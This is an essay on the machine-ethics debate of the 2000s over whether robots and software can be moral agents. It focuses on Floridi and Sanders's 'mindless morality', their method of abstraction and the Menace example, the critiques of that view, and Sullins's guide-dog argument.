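# Machine ethics around 2008 and the debate over whether robots can be moral agents

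## The question and the field around 2008

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could take ethical considerations into account in their own decisions, and whether they should. It took shape in the 2000s, when philosophers and computer scientists began to expect that robots and programs would do more without a person directing each step. Work on such machines raised the question of whether a machine can be a moral agent, something that itself does right or wrong, or whether the right and wrong always lie with the people behind it. The field's founders and critics argued over this between about 2004 and 2011, and a good share of the papers came out in 2008.

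### A robot that keeps back the medicine

Suppose a care robot looks after an old woman's painkillers. One evening she asks for a tablet, but the robot keeps the drawer shut because too little time has passed since her last recorded dose. The record is wrong because she dropped that tablet and never swallowed it, and she spends the night in pain.

Most people would look for a human culprit, perhaps a programmer who gave her no way to correct the record, a company that sold the robot before it was ready, or a nurse who set the interval carelessly. Saying that the robot did wrong could mean only that the harm came from the robot, since nobody chose that evening to refuse her and the refusal came out of the machine's own processing. It could also mean that the robot deserves blame and should answer for what it did. Many people would agree that the harm came from the robot and still find it absurd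 to blame it.

We usually think of technology as a tool and blame its user when someone gets hurt, so the question of whether the tool is a moral agent doesn't arise. John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, thought that robot carers challenged this view. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) asked whether a human nurse's duties towards patients carry over when a robot does the nursing. One could answer that the situation only seems to involve morality because the robot's humanlike shape or clever programming creates that illusion in the onlooker. One could also call the situation "pseudo-moral", meaning that it is partly moral but the robot lacks something a full moral agent has. Sullins held that such situations are real moral situations, even if they are new.

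The painkiller case is invented, but it is close to reality. In November 2008 a panel on machine ethics, at a symposium on artificial intelligence in the care of the elderly, watched a video of a small mobile robot that could do little more than set and give reminders. A post on the blog of *Moral Machines* (2008), a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, describes the scene. The robot asked a woman whether she had taken her medicine, had her show it the empty pill box, and then lectured her on the medicine's importance while a relative watched over the internet. Later it reminded her of a television programme. She told it to go away because she had company, and it replied, "You don't love me anymore." The post objects to the paternalism, to watching her without any sign that she had agreed, and to a machine that invites affection it cannot return. It concludes that concern about the ethical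 behaviour of such systems is overdue. The video supports that conclusion, but not the further idea that the robot was the wrongdoer, since a more thoughtful designer could have avoided every fault the post describes.

### Agents, patients and two meanings of "moral agent"

An agent, in the broad sense common in this literature, is something that acts on its surroundings and is not merely acted on by them. An artificial agent is an agent that people have made, with or without a body. *Moral Machines* uses the spelling "(ro)bots" to cover both physical robots and software. A moral patient is something that others can wrong or benefit, and to which they therefore owe moral consideration.

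A moral agent is an entity that can do right or wrong, but philosophers disagree about what else the term requires. Brey (2014) surveyed the philosophical definitions and found that they tend to stress three features: a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to keep to moral standards; and it bears moral responsibility for what it does. Some authors define the term almost entirely by responsibility. Kenneth Einar Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, uses it for something that others may properly hold accountable for its behaviour. In contrast, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), of the Information Ethics Group at Oxford, define a moral agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* as an entity that can perform actions for good or evil, and they do not require it to have free will, mental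 states or responsibility.

So "moral agent" means a source of good or harm in one paper and a being that can deserve blame in another. The care robot might qualify as a source, but it would need a good deal more to qualify for blame, and writers disagree about what. "Accountable" also has two meanings. In Himma's usage an accountable being is a fit target for blame, whereas Floridi and Sanders use "accountability" for being the source of a morally good or bad effect, whether or not one deserves blame for it. Using separate words for these meanings would not entirely end the dispute, because people also disagree about what follows from calling the robot a source, and in particular about whether this excuses its makers.

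In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reprinted under that title in a 2011 collection, Floridi and Sanders use classes to describe how moral agents could relate to moral patients. Let A be the class of all entities that can in principle be "sources or senders of moral action", and P the class of all that can receive it. If A = P, every entity that can do wrong can also be wronged, and vice versa. If A is a proper part of P, some entities, such as infants, can be wronged but cannot do wrong. Floridi and Sanders dismiss as utterly unrealistic the possibility that A and P have no members in common. They are almost as dismissive of the two remaining arrangements, in which P is a proper part of A or the classes only partly overlap. Each would require a pure agent, which acts morally on the world but could never be wronged; their example is Aristotle's God.

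A robot that does wrong but feels nothing looks like a pure agent of this kind. Floridi and Sanders had offered a way to avoid this conclusion in an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, which argued that artificial agents can receive evil as well as commit it, even where no biologically sentient being takes part. Anyone who thinks that only a being with feelings can be wronged cannot accept this argument.

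"Responsible" is just as ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the concept overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, causality and the duties of a role, and that people apply it both to the past, to settle who was at fault, and to the future, to settle who must do what. Someone can therefore call the care robot responsible without blaming it. "The robot is responsible for the evening tablets" assigns it a job, and "The robot was responsible for her bad night" can mean only that it caused the bad night.

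The term "artificial moral agent" is ambiguous in the same ways. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen apply it to limited systems that can to some extent evaluate the ethics of their actions, for instance whether they must violate a property right to protect a privacy right. They allow that machines with complete human moral capacities may always remain science fiction. Sullins makes the stronger claim that robots are real moral agents in certain circumstances, though he denies that they must be persons to be so. Nobody can answer whether artificial moral agents exist, or could exist, without first saying which sense of the term they mean.

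### From 2000 to 2011

Writing on machine ethics began before the 2000s. Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, Peter Danielson published the book *Artificial Morality* in 1992, and in 1997 Daniel Dennett asked who is to blame when HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, kills. Later authors most often treat "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" as a starting point. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published this paper in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2000. Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, recounts in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he brought in Varner, an ethicist.

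*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* followed in the journal *Minds and Machines* in August 2004 and became the main target for critics. Even Johnson and Miller (2008), in their critical paper *Un-making artificial moral agents*, called it a seminal work that had catalysed attention to the moral status of computer systems that perform tasks for people.

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held eight symposia in Arlington, Virginia, from 4 to 6 November 2005, including one on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005). Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen co-chaired the machine ethics symposium, which the Andersons later described as the first international one on the subject. Its contents page lists nineteen papers, including a design for a household robot that runs on utilitarian principles, several attempts to put ethical rules into logic, and a critical comparison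 of machine ethics with human ethics.

Three papers from 2006 set out positions that kept recurring in the later debate. James Moor's "The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics" appeared in the July/August issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Deborah Johnson's "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, and Sullins's paper in the *International Review of Information Ethics* in December.

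Several publications on robotics and ethics appeared close together in 2008. Much of the January issue of *AI & Society* covered the subject, including a paper by Michael Decker on caregiving robots. Steve Torrance introduced the journal's April special issue, *Ethics and artificial agents* (2008). The September issue of *Ethics and Information Technology* included Johnson and Miller's paper and one by Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf on the ethics of designing artificial agents. The same journal published Himma's paper online in August 2008 and in print in 2009.

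*Moral Machines* has two dates for a similar reason. The publisher's press release on the book's blog gives 13 November 2008 as the publication date, while the blog's header, by Wallach and Allen (2008), refers to "their OUP 2009 book". The book came out in late 2008 with 2009 as its imprint year, and citations with either year refer to the same text. The magazine *Philosophy Now* devoted an issue to machine morality in March 2009. In 2011 Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics*, which brought together older papers, including the one by Floridi and Sanders.

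The papers of 2008 came from several years of work that reached print at about the same time, rather than from any one event that year. dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 22, 2007/2008* lists seven articles after the editorial in the April issue. Three have the same titles as papers from the 2005 symposium: Susan Leigh Anderson's on Asimov's laws, Selmer Bringsjord's on ethical robots, and one by Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit on ways of modelling human moral faculties. The September papers were responding to a 2004 article.

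### The people and their machines

Even the field's name was unsettled. Wallach's editorial for *Philosophy Now*, *The Conscience Of The Machine*, lists "Machine Morality, Machine Ethics, Friendly AI, Artificial Morality, and Roboethics" as labels for one field. Others distinguished the labels, using "roboethics" for the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) wanted a single robot ethics to cover the ethical systems inside robots, the conduct of the people who design and use them, and how people treat robots.

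Many of the participants, including Moor, Johnson and Floridi, came from computer ethics, an established field concerned with what people do with computers. Allen and Torrance came from the philosophy of mind, which helps to explain why consciousness takes up so much of the discussion. Bringsjord worked on artificial intelligence and logic, and David Calverley wrote on whether a machine could be a legal person. The Andersons worked together. Michael is a computer scientist and Susan is a philosopher who specialises in applied ethics, according to the author note to their *Robot Be Good*. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) called machine ethics inherently interdisciplinary and warned that making ethical decisions every day does not make an engineer an expert on ethics.

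Most of the roboticists who joined the debate did so through military robots. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech argued that intelligent battlefield robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney wrote a report, sponsored by the US Navy, on the risks and ethics of autonomous military robots. Arkin and Lilia Moshkina also ran an online survey, which closed in October 2007 with 430 full responses. According to a summary on the blog of *Moral Machines*, 67 per cent of respondents with robotics research experience thought that robots would make it easier to start wars.

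Machine ethics was a small field, and its members corrected one another in public. Ten days after *Moral Machines* came out, a post on its authors' own blog complained that the book had misdescribed MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for advising on medical dilemmas, including which list of ethical duties the program used. Complaints also came from outside the field. *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, by a rejected author, objected that every paper on implementation worked through logic, except for one by Marcello Guarini on neural networks, and that nobody had considered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The charge about logic seems a little too sweeping, since one of the nineteen titles promises a contribution from statistics, but the complaint fits the list fairly well. Writers in this debate usually picture a machine with ethics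 as one that applies rules or principles somebody has written down.

The machines available as examples were modest. People had bought millions of robot vacuum cleaners, such as iRobot's Roomba, and Sony had sold a robot dog, AIBO. Rudimentary robots made deliveries in hospitals and guided visitors in museums. Some systems had no body, such as email spam filters and the programs that approve card payments and trade shares within seconds. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in Philosophy Now, gives an example of built-in vice, the "spam zombie", which is a computer that a virus has set to send junk mail to many people.

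Weapons made the stakes of the debate clearer, but a robotic weapon is not necessarily autonomous. Sullins distinguishes telerobots, which an operator controls from a distance, from autonomous robots, whose own programming makes at least some of the major decisions about their actions. The Predator drone of those years was a telerobot. Its human operators made the important decisions, so Sullins does not count it as a moral agent. A vacuum cleaner that picks its own path across the floor is autonomous in the roboticist's sense, which made it a stronger candidate for moral agency than the drone, even though the drone was more lethal.

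In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding fourteen. Early reports conflicted over whether hardware or software had failed. Wallach and Allen cite the accident in the introduction to *Moral Machines* and predict a catastrophe "within the next few years" from a computer acting without human oversight. They imagine a day in July 2012 when a bank's trading program drives up the price of oil, power-grid software responds by switching to coal, a generator explodes, and airport security software treats the blackout as a possible terrorist attack. Hundreds of people die. Each program does what it was built to do but has no means of weighing harm to people, and the disaster results from their interaction. Wallach and Allen conclude that the systems themselves need some capacity for moral decisions. A reader could as easily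 conclude that nobody should have connected the systems in that way.

### The main positions

Floridi and Sanders hold that a thing can be a moral agent without having a mind. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri were still weighing that claim against the standard account in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (2026). Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if it runs without anyone's direct control, if people can explain its behaviour only by ascribing good or bad intentions to it, and if it behaves as though it had a responsibility to someone. Coeckelbergh looks for a way to bring artificial agents into moral discussion without giving up the intuition that humans are special. Moor, the Andersons, and Wallach and Allen leave full moral agency aside and ask how to build a machine that can identify ethical considerations and act on them. Johnson grants that computer systems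 matter morally but denies that they are moral agents. Bringsjord also denies that robots are moral agents, arguing that a robot either does only what people have programmed it to do or acts at random. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, sets out the "Organic view", which holds that computational machines are unlikely ever to be sentient and so cannot be moral agents in the full sense. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, hold the designer responsible even when the program can change itself.

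## Moral agents without minds: Floridi and Sanders

Floridi and Sanders thought that moral philosophy had become lopsided. Since the 1960s, environmental ethicists had expanded the class of moral patients by arguing that people can wrong animals and other parts of nature, but few philosophers had asked whether the class of moral agents should grow as well. Business ethicists had counted companies as moral agents, but only as collections of human agents. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders proposed counting software and robots too, without first settling whether a machine can have a mind. They called this approach "mind-less morality".

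### Choosing what to observe

Two people may disagree about whether something is an agent because they are considering different features of it. Floridi and Sanders's remedy, the method of abstraction, is to specify the relevant features before arguing. They saw a precedent in Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Turing first specified the setting, a typed conversation with an unseen partner, and only then asked whether a machine could pass.

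*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders 2004) starts with the typed variable, a name together with the set of values it can take. A typed variable becomes an observable once someone says which feature of the system it stands for. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. One could describe a traffic light in Rome with a single observable, colour, whose values are red, amber and green. In Oxford the same observable would need a fourth value, because British lights show red and amber together for part of the cycle. Neither version records how bright the light is or how long it has been on. An engineer building the light would want a wavelength instead of a colour word, and would then be working at a lower, more detailed level. Some combinations of values never occur (the four lights at a working junction are never all green), so a full description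 also needs a condition that specifies which combinations are possible. Floridi and Sanders call this condition the system's behaviour.

Leaving out some of a system's features can make it look random. Floridi and Sanders imagine a spectator who watches a game of chess only by its files, the columns that run from one player to the other. The spectator would know which pieces stand in each column but not how far up the board they are. A rook that moved along its column would seem to stay still, and whether a move captured anything would seem to be a matter of luck. Chess involves no luck, so the appearance of it would come from the choice of observables. A second spectator who saw only the rows would have the same problem, but the two together could reconstruct the whole game.

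A thing's state, at a given level, is the set of values its observables have at that moment, and a change from one state to another is a transition. Floridi and Sanders call a transition external if it involves input or output and internal if it doesn't. The transition rules determine which transitions the thing makes from each state. For the care robot that kept back the painkillers, the observables could be whether the drawer is open and whether enough time has passed since the last recorded dose. The old woman's request would be an input. The end of the waiting time would be an internal transition, since it happens without anyone doing anything to the robot.

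### What makes something an agent

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders begin with a human being called Jan and ask what makes Jan an agent of any kind, moral or not. At a very high level of abstraction, Jan is an agent because Jan causes changes in the surroundings. An earthquake does that too, so this level leaves out too much, and they add three criteria.

An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment can act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it. It must also be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that an observer at the given level of abstraction would see it as learning from experience. Autonomy in this sense is a weak requirement, since a thing can change its own state without governing its conduct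 by reasons or doing anything technically impressive.

A rock watched through a video camera for thirty seconds is not interactive, autonomous or adaptable. A hospital thermostat that takes in data about the patients and adjusts the heating is interactive, but not autonomous or adaptable. Floridi and Sanders imagine a later model that can act on its own and revise its operating criteria, and they count it as an agent. A company also qualifies because it deals with employees and other firms, makes decisions internally and changes its strategies.

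The care robot responds to requests and its state changes as time passes, but it applies the same waiting time whatever happens to the patient. On these criteria it is not an agent, so it cannot be a moral agent, even though its own processing produced the harm. It would come closer to qualifying if it adjusted the waiting time based on how earlier patients had fared.

### The machine made of matchboxes

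Learning is the hardest of the criteria to define, and Floridi and Sanders explain it with a device that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine) plays noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe. It has a matchbox for each of about 300 positions in which it could have to move. Each box contains coloured beads, with a different colour for each free square. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the square that matches its colour.

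After the game, the operator adjusts the boxes Menace used. If Menace lost, the beads it picked stay out. If the game was a draw, each of those beads goes back with one copy, and if Menace won, with three. Suppose a box holds four beads, one for each of four squares, so each square has a 1 in 4 chance of being played. After a win, four of the seven beads in the box are for the square Menace played. After a draw, two of five are, and after a loss, none of the remaining three are, so Menace will never play that square from that position again. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

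Floridi and Sanders describe Menace at three levels of abstraction.

| Level | What one observes | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board at each turn and the result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament | A long run of games and results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | The games, the boxes and the written instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

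A single game is too short to show any learning. Over a tournament, an observer can see from the results that Menace's way of choosing moves is changing, so it counts as adaptable and therefore as an agent. But someone who can also look into the boxes finds that Menace has followed one fixed procedure from the start, drawing a bead from the right box and updating the beads afterwards. The apparent change in its rules was a change in the contents of the boxes, which are part of its state, so Menace is no longer an agent at this level.

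The same happens with a paint that changes its electrical properties when a structure vibrates in a way that could lead to fractures. To someone who observes only the electrical properties, the paint changes for no visible reason, so it looks only autonomous. To someone who also observes the vibrations, it seems to adapt to them, so it counts as an agent. If one adds a model of how the paint works, the changes follow directly from the input, and the paint no longer counts as an agent.

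Floridi and Sanders think this matters for ordinary software because most users can't read the code. A filter that learns which emails its owner wants is an agent at the level that suits the owner, who sees messages arrive and get sorted. Someone reading the program sees it following rules.

### One kills, one cures

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent in this sense is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of a "morally qualifiable" action, defined as one that can cause moral good or evil. This rule leaves open whether good and evil depend on results, intentions or principles.

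Floridi and Sanders give the example of two agents, H and W, who look after a patient in hospital. An observer watches through a security camera and can see how interactive, autonomous and adaptable each of them is. Both agents record facts about the patient's health, make flexible decisions using old and new information, and revise their procedures after seeing which treatments worked. Then H kills the patient, while W cures her. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but the observer can't tell which is which at this level of abstraction. They conclude that anyone who counts one as a moral agent must count the other as well.

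The conclusion follows only if the observer has seen everything that matters. Someone who thinks murder requires an intention to kill will say that the camera didn't record the most important thing about H. The example doesn't refute this objection, but anyone who raises it has to say which missing feature would make the difference.

The rule also assumes that we already know what moral good and evil are. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri trace the theory back to Floridi's wider "information ethics", in which everything that exists is an informational entity with some intrinsic worth, and evil consists of damaging or destroying such entities. Few readers will accept all of that, but the case of H and W only requires them to agree that a patient's death is bad, which is true on nearly any account.

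### Goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility

Floridi and Sanders consider that an opponent might want to add goals to the camera's view. Many programs behave in a goal-directed way, so H and W could both pass that test, and the observer would still be unable to tell them apart. Floridi and Sanders leave goals out because they want a level that also suits groups and organisations, where many parties may together cause a bad outcome that none of them aimed at.

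Another objection is that a moral agent has to mean what it does, want to do it and know that it is doing it. These are intentional states, meaning states that are about something. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody can reliably look into an agent's mind from outside, so a sound analysis should rely only on what one can observe. They also point out that someone who judges actions by their consequences could describe people as zombies without feelings or intentions and still treat them as moral agents, because their actions would still make others better or worse off. In their view, intentions matter later, when we ask whether the agent deserves praise or blame.

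On freedom, Floridi and Sanders want to stay out of the debate over determinism. They say that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. I find this the weakest of the replies, given the chess example.

A program can look non-deterministic to someone who can't see its code, even when the code fully determines what it does. Its apparent freedom then reflects only the observer's ignorance. Menace does draw its beads at random, but a random draw isn't much like a choice either.

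Floridi and Sanders think that only the objection from responsibility has real strength. On this objection, a moral agent is something we could in principle put on trial, so a program can't be a moral agent. They grant that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, but answer that the objection reduces all moral evaluation to finding out who deserves what, which they call a "juridical fallacy". An agent can be accountable simply as the source of a good or bad effect. To be responsible, and so deserve praise or blame, it must also have the right intentional states. When HAL kills, in the case Dennett wrote about, HAL is accountable if it meets the criteria for an agent, but it is not responsible.

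Floridi and Sanders offer several cases in which an agent is a source of good or evil without being morally responsible for it. Good parents evaluate what small children do long before the children are responsible for it. But children will grow up to be responsible, so Floridi and Sanders add the search-and-rescue dog. It helps save lives, but it treats the search as a game, and nobody could hold it morally responsible for the result. They still consider the dog a moral agent because it is a source of good. Their last case is Oedipus, who killed his father despite trying not to and married his mother without meaning to. Floridi and Sanders see the tragedy in his being the source of these evils without being responsible for them.

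These cases show that we can trace good and bad effects to something we don't blame. They are weaker evidence that every such source is a moral agent. Oedipus is an adult who understands right and wrong but has an excuse, so he is a moral agent on the traditional view too. The dog is a better test because it never had that understanding. But a skeptic can say that the dog did something useful, that its trainers deserve the moral credit, and that rewarding it is simply how people train dogs.

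### What the larger class is for

The last objection is that, even if Floridi and Sanders are right about everything else, it is unclear what we gain by enlarging the class of moral agents. They answer that doing so lets us stop searching for a guilty human when there may not be one. Teams write software, managers make some of the decisions, and programmers use components whose origin they may not know. Programs can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and some are generated by other programs. If we insist that a person must be to blame for every bad result, we may blame someone unfairly.

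In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders recall that philosophers traditionally separate moral evil, such as war and torture, which comes from human agency, from natural evil, such as floods and disease. Harm from autonomous software fits neither category well, because people made the software but may not have chosen the harm. Calling the software accountable gives us something to evaluate and correct without punishing it, just as people can build higher banks to prevent a flood without punishing the river.

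The comparison with the river shows that the argument hardly depends on moral agency. People raised river banks for centuries without thinking that rivers did wrong. Floridi and Sanders would say that a river isn't an agent because it isn't adaptable. That's true at most levels of abstraction one would choose, but it doesn't explain why repairing something adaptable should count as a response to wrongdoing.

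### Putting a number on good and evil

Floridi and Sanders also wanted a way to judge an artificial agent without looking for a conscience. They use a threshold function, *f*, which takes the current values, *v*, of all the observables at a level and returns another value. People agree in advance on a limit for this value, called the tolerance, *T*. The agent is morally good as long as *f*(*v*) ≤ *T* at all times, and morally evil if some action takes *f*(*v*) above *T*.

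In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders judged an email filter's action bad if it sorted any message wrongly. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* proposes a more realistic standard for a filter that keeps learning, a maximum percentage of errors. Suppose the tolerance is 2 per cent and the filter has handled 1,000 messages, throwing away 12 that the owner wanted and letting through 6 pieces of junk. Its error rate is 1.8 per cent, so the filter is good. With three more errors the rate would be 2.1 per cent, and the filter would be evil.

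Someone has to decide what goes into the sum. This function gives a lost job offer and an unwanted advertisement the same weight. If each lost message counted ten times as much as a piece of junk, the same 18 errors would give a score of 126 per 1,000 messages, or 12.6 per cent, and the filter would fail badly. People also have to choose the period over which errors are counted. A filter that gets one of its first ten messages wrong has an error rate of 10 per cent, so it would count as evil at that point unless people allowed it time to learn. Floridi and Sanders accept that human beings set the tolerance by ethical judgement. The same goes for the choice of function. The result is a useful measure of whether the filter met a standard, but people alone set that standard.

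Floridi and Sanders even give Menace a moral threshold, admitting that this takes "a little contrivance". Suppose a company sells a computer game with something like Menace as the opponent. If the program still loses after an agreed number of practice games, customers will find it too easy and the product may fail, so the program counts as unethical, though most people would call it a weak player. Any performance target can become a moral threshold in this way, and the formula provides no way to identify which targets are moral ones.

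Floridi and Sanders found that nearly all of the 16 guidelines in the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery adopted for its members in 1992 made sense for artificial agents, with "improve public understanding" as the doubtful case. They then matched human sanctions with equivalents for artificial agents that act wrongly. Social disapproval, which aims to change behaviour, corresponds to monitoring and modifying the program. Isolation corresponds to moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and capital punishment corresponds to deleting it without a backup. Antivirus software already did much of this when it repaired, quarantined or deleted infected files. Floridi and Sanders also suggested that it might be time to consider agencies for policing artificial agents.

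### Who chooses the level

Everything in the theory depends on the level of abstraction, so critics have asked who chooses it. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, Johnson and Miller objected that morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and criteria. To find more moral agents at another level and present this as a discovery about morality would assume what Floridi and Sanders had to prove. Floridi and Sanders would need an independent reason for preferring their level, and Johnson and Miller did not find one.

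In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders answer the general worry that "anything goes" once people state their level by saying that we can compare and rank levels. A better level fits together with other levels, makes fuller use of the same data, and better explains and predicts what we need it to. This is a good answer. Describing a hospital only by the colour of its walls, for example, would be a bad choice of level for almost any purpose.

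The ranking may favour the wrong level for their argument. Someone who can count the beads in Menace's boxes knows the exact odds of its next move, while someone who sees only the results of a tournament has to estimate them. Looking inside the boxes therefore seems better for prediction and use of data, but at that level Menace isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the best level depends on one's purpose, and that the owner of an email filter has no use for its code. But the programmer does have a use for it, so the filter would be a moral agent for the owner and not for the programmer. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses the same method to show differences between computers and human moral agents, which suggests that the method by itself doesn't support either side.

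In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas (2012) went further and denied that any levels of abstraction are natural. Floridi and Sanders had described some levels as natural, including those at which speech-recognition software counts as an agent. Lucas concluded that the level they use for H and W is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality naturally. He also found difficulties in their three criteria and called their examples particularly problematic.

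One of Floridi and Sanders's own examples supports his point. They say that a swinging pendulum looks autonomous if one ignores gravity and air resistance. It becomes adaptive if one includes air resistance, and interactive if one also observes the whistling sound it makes. Taken at face value, this makes a whistling pendulum an agent, and presumably a moral agent if it could harm someone. Floridi and Sanders insist elsewhere that most things are not agents at any level, and they call it absurd to discuss the moral accountability of the magnetic strip that holds a knife to the kitchen wall. The pendulum example suggests that their criteria exclude such things less firmly than they hoped.

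### When someone reads the code

The case of Menace raises a further problem, because it is hard to see how the moral status of an act could depend on whether someone else knows how the agent works. If a company published the code of its email filter, every user could view the filter at the level of abstraction where it merely follows rules. The filter would then lose its claim to be a moral agent, even though it sorted messages exactly as before.

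Human beings might face the same problem. Floridi and Sanders mention the view, which they associate with followers of Hobbes, that science will one day describe a person as an automaton with known states and transition rules, but they don't commit themselves to it. Suppose it came true and a scientist could trace everything Jan learns to changes in Jan's brain that follow fixed rules. At that level Jan would no longer be adaptable, and so no longer an agent. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that Jan could no longer do wrong. A defender of Floridi and Sanders can use this to show that machines and people are in the same position, while a critic will take it as a sign that the criterion for adaptability is faulty.

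The critic seems to be right about the criterion, but we may be able to repair it. We could call something adaptable if its experience changes how it later responds to the same situation. Menace and Jan both meet that test, whether or not we look inside Menace's boxes. Floridi and Sanders come close to this definition when they remark that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if the transition rules are a visible part of the agent's internal state. That remark is hard to reconcile with their claim that Menace stops being adaptable once we can see its boxes. The repair would make agency less dependent on the observer, but it would not show that learning makes something capable of right and wrong.

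### A discovery or a new definition

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, of the University of Tehran, develop this last point. They defend the standard account, on which a moral agent needs mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and they distinguish actions, which we explain by the agent's mental states, from mere behaviour. We explain why someone drinks a glass of milk by saying that he is thirsty and believes the milk will help. A hiring program that rejects an applicant may cause an injustice, but we can't explain the rejection by the program's view of justice, because it has no understanding of justice. On this account the rejection is mere behaviour, so the program can't have acted wrongly.

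They also reject the argument that we should leave mental states out because we can't observe them. Nobody directly feels another person's pain either, yet pain is central to our moral judgements. This seems right. Intentions are hard to check, which is a reason to be careful about attributing them but not a reason to think they don't matter. Floridi and Sanders accept that intentions matter for responsibility, but they still need a reason other than convenience for leaving them out of moral agency.

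Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also accuse Floridi of sliding from "at some level, this thing counts as a moral agent" to "this thing really is a moral agent". Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker doesn't give it a mind. The accusation is a little unfair to Floridi and Sanders's official position, because they deny that anything is an agent apart from a level of abstraction and so wouldn't accept the word "really". But they also say without qualification that the class of moral agents must include artificial ones, and that claim sounds much less striking with "at a level that leaves out intentions" added to it.

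Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri consider the objection that the standard account is just a prejudice in favour of humans. They answer that the link between agency and mind comes from what an action is, and that the standard account also excludes some humans, such as infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. They accept that machines play a moral role. A system that gets drivers to fasten their seat belts makes things better, as does an algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination from lending. But they think we can say this without calling either system a moral agent.

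Floridi and Sanders could accept nearly every fact in this account and still prefer their own vocabulary. Both sides agree that the hiring program can cause injustice, that nobody should blame it, and that somebody ought to fix it. To that extent, Floridi and Sanders have given "moral agent" a new meaning. The H and W case shows that this meaning is coherent, but not that we need it. We already modify, isolate and delete faulty programs without accusing them of anything. The best reason for adopting the new vocabulary is the argument about guilty humans, which depends on whether there are harms for which no person is responsible. Calling a program accountable can't settle whether such harms exist, because a program can be the source of a harm while its makers remain fully to blame for it.

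## Robots judged by conduct and role: Sullins and Coeckelbergh

Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders's view but brings back, in a weakened form, the intentions and responsibility that they left out. He argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person if it acts on its own and behaves as if it had intentions and duties, and that such a robot would have moral rights as well as responsibilities. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that questions about responsibility and rights don't arise for authors who borrow their sense of "agent" from software engineering. Sullins borrows his sense of "autonomy" from engineers but still attributes responsibilities and rights to such robots.

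Sullins doesn't define a person, but mainly denies that a moral agent needs what people usually associate with persons, such as consciousness, a soul or free will. He argues partly that strict requirements may exclude human beings too. For instance, when Bringsjord objects that his robot PERI only follows its program or a random factor, Sullins replies that culture and upbringing program people as well. He also reports that Joseph Emile Nadeau had accepted that humans would be excluded. Nadeau thought that an action is free only if the agent has fully reasoned it out, and that only something running a strict logical theorem prover could do this. On this view, androids built that way would be the first moral agents on earth.

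### Guide dogs

Sullins counts domesticated dogs as a technology because people have bred them for their own purposes for thousands of years. But he thinks guide dogs don't fit the usual picture of technology as a mere tool, because when a guide dog helps a blind person, we praise the dog as well as the trainer's skill.

Sullins gives two reasons for thinking the dog deserves moral praise in its own right. One is that anything that does its job well has moral value equal to that of the actions it makes possible. The other, which he admits is more contentious, is that animals have wants, desires and well-being of their own. This may give the dog moral rights and perhaps "some meagre moral responsibilities".

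The first reason also applies to a white cane. A good cane helps its owner cross the road safely, but nobody thinks this makes it a moral agent. The second reason separates the dog from the cane, but only because the dog has wants and a life that can go well or badly. A robot would need these too. Sullins mentions the "interests" of a future robot carer in passing, but he gives no reason to think it would have any.

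Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), call analogies between robots and animals misleading in discussions of robots' moral status, legal liability and the effect of cruelty to robots on how people treat one another. Their main reason is that animals suffer and robots do not. John Danaher replied in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that they assert this difference more than they argue for it. He says we can't observe an animal's feelings directly, so we have to go by behaviour, and a robot that behaved like a sentient animal would deserve the same treatment.

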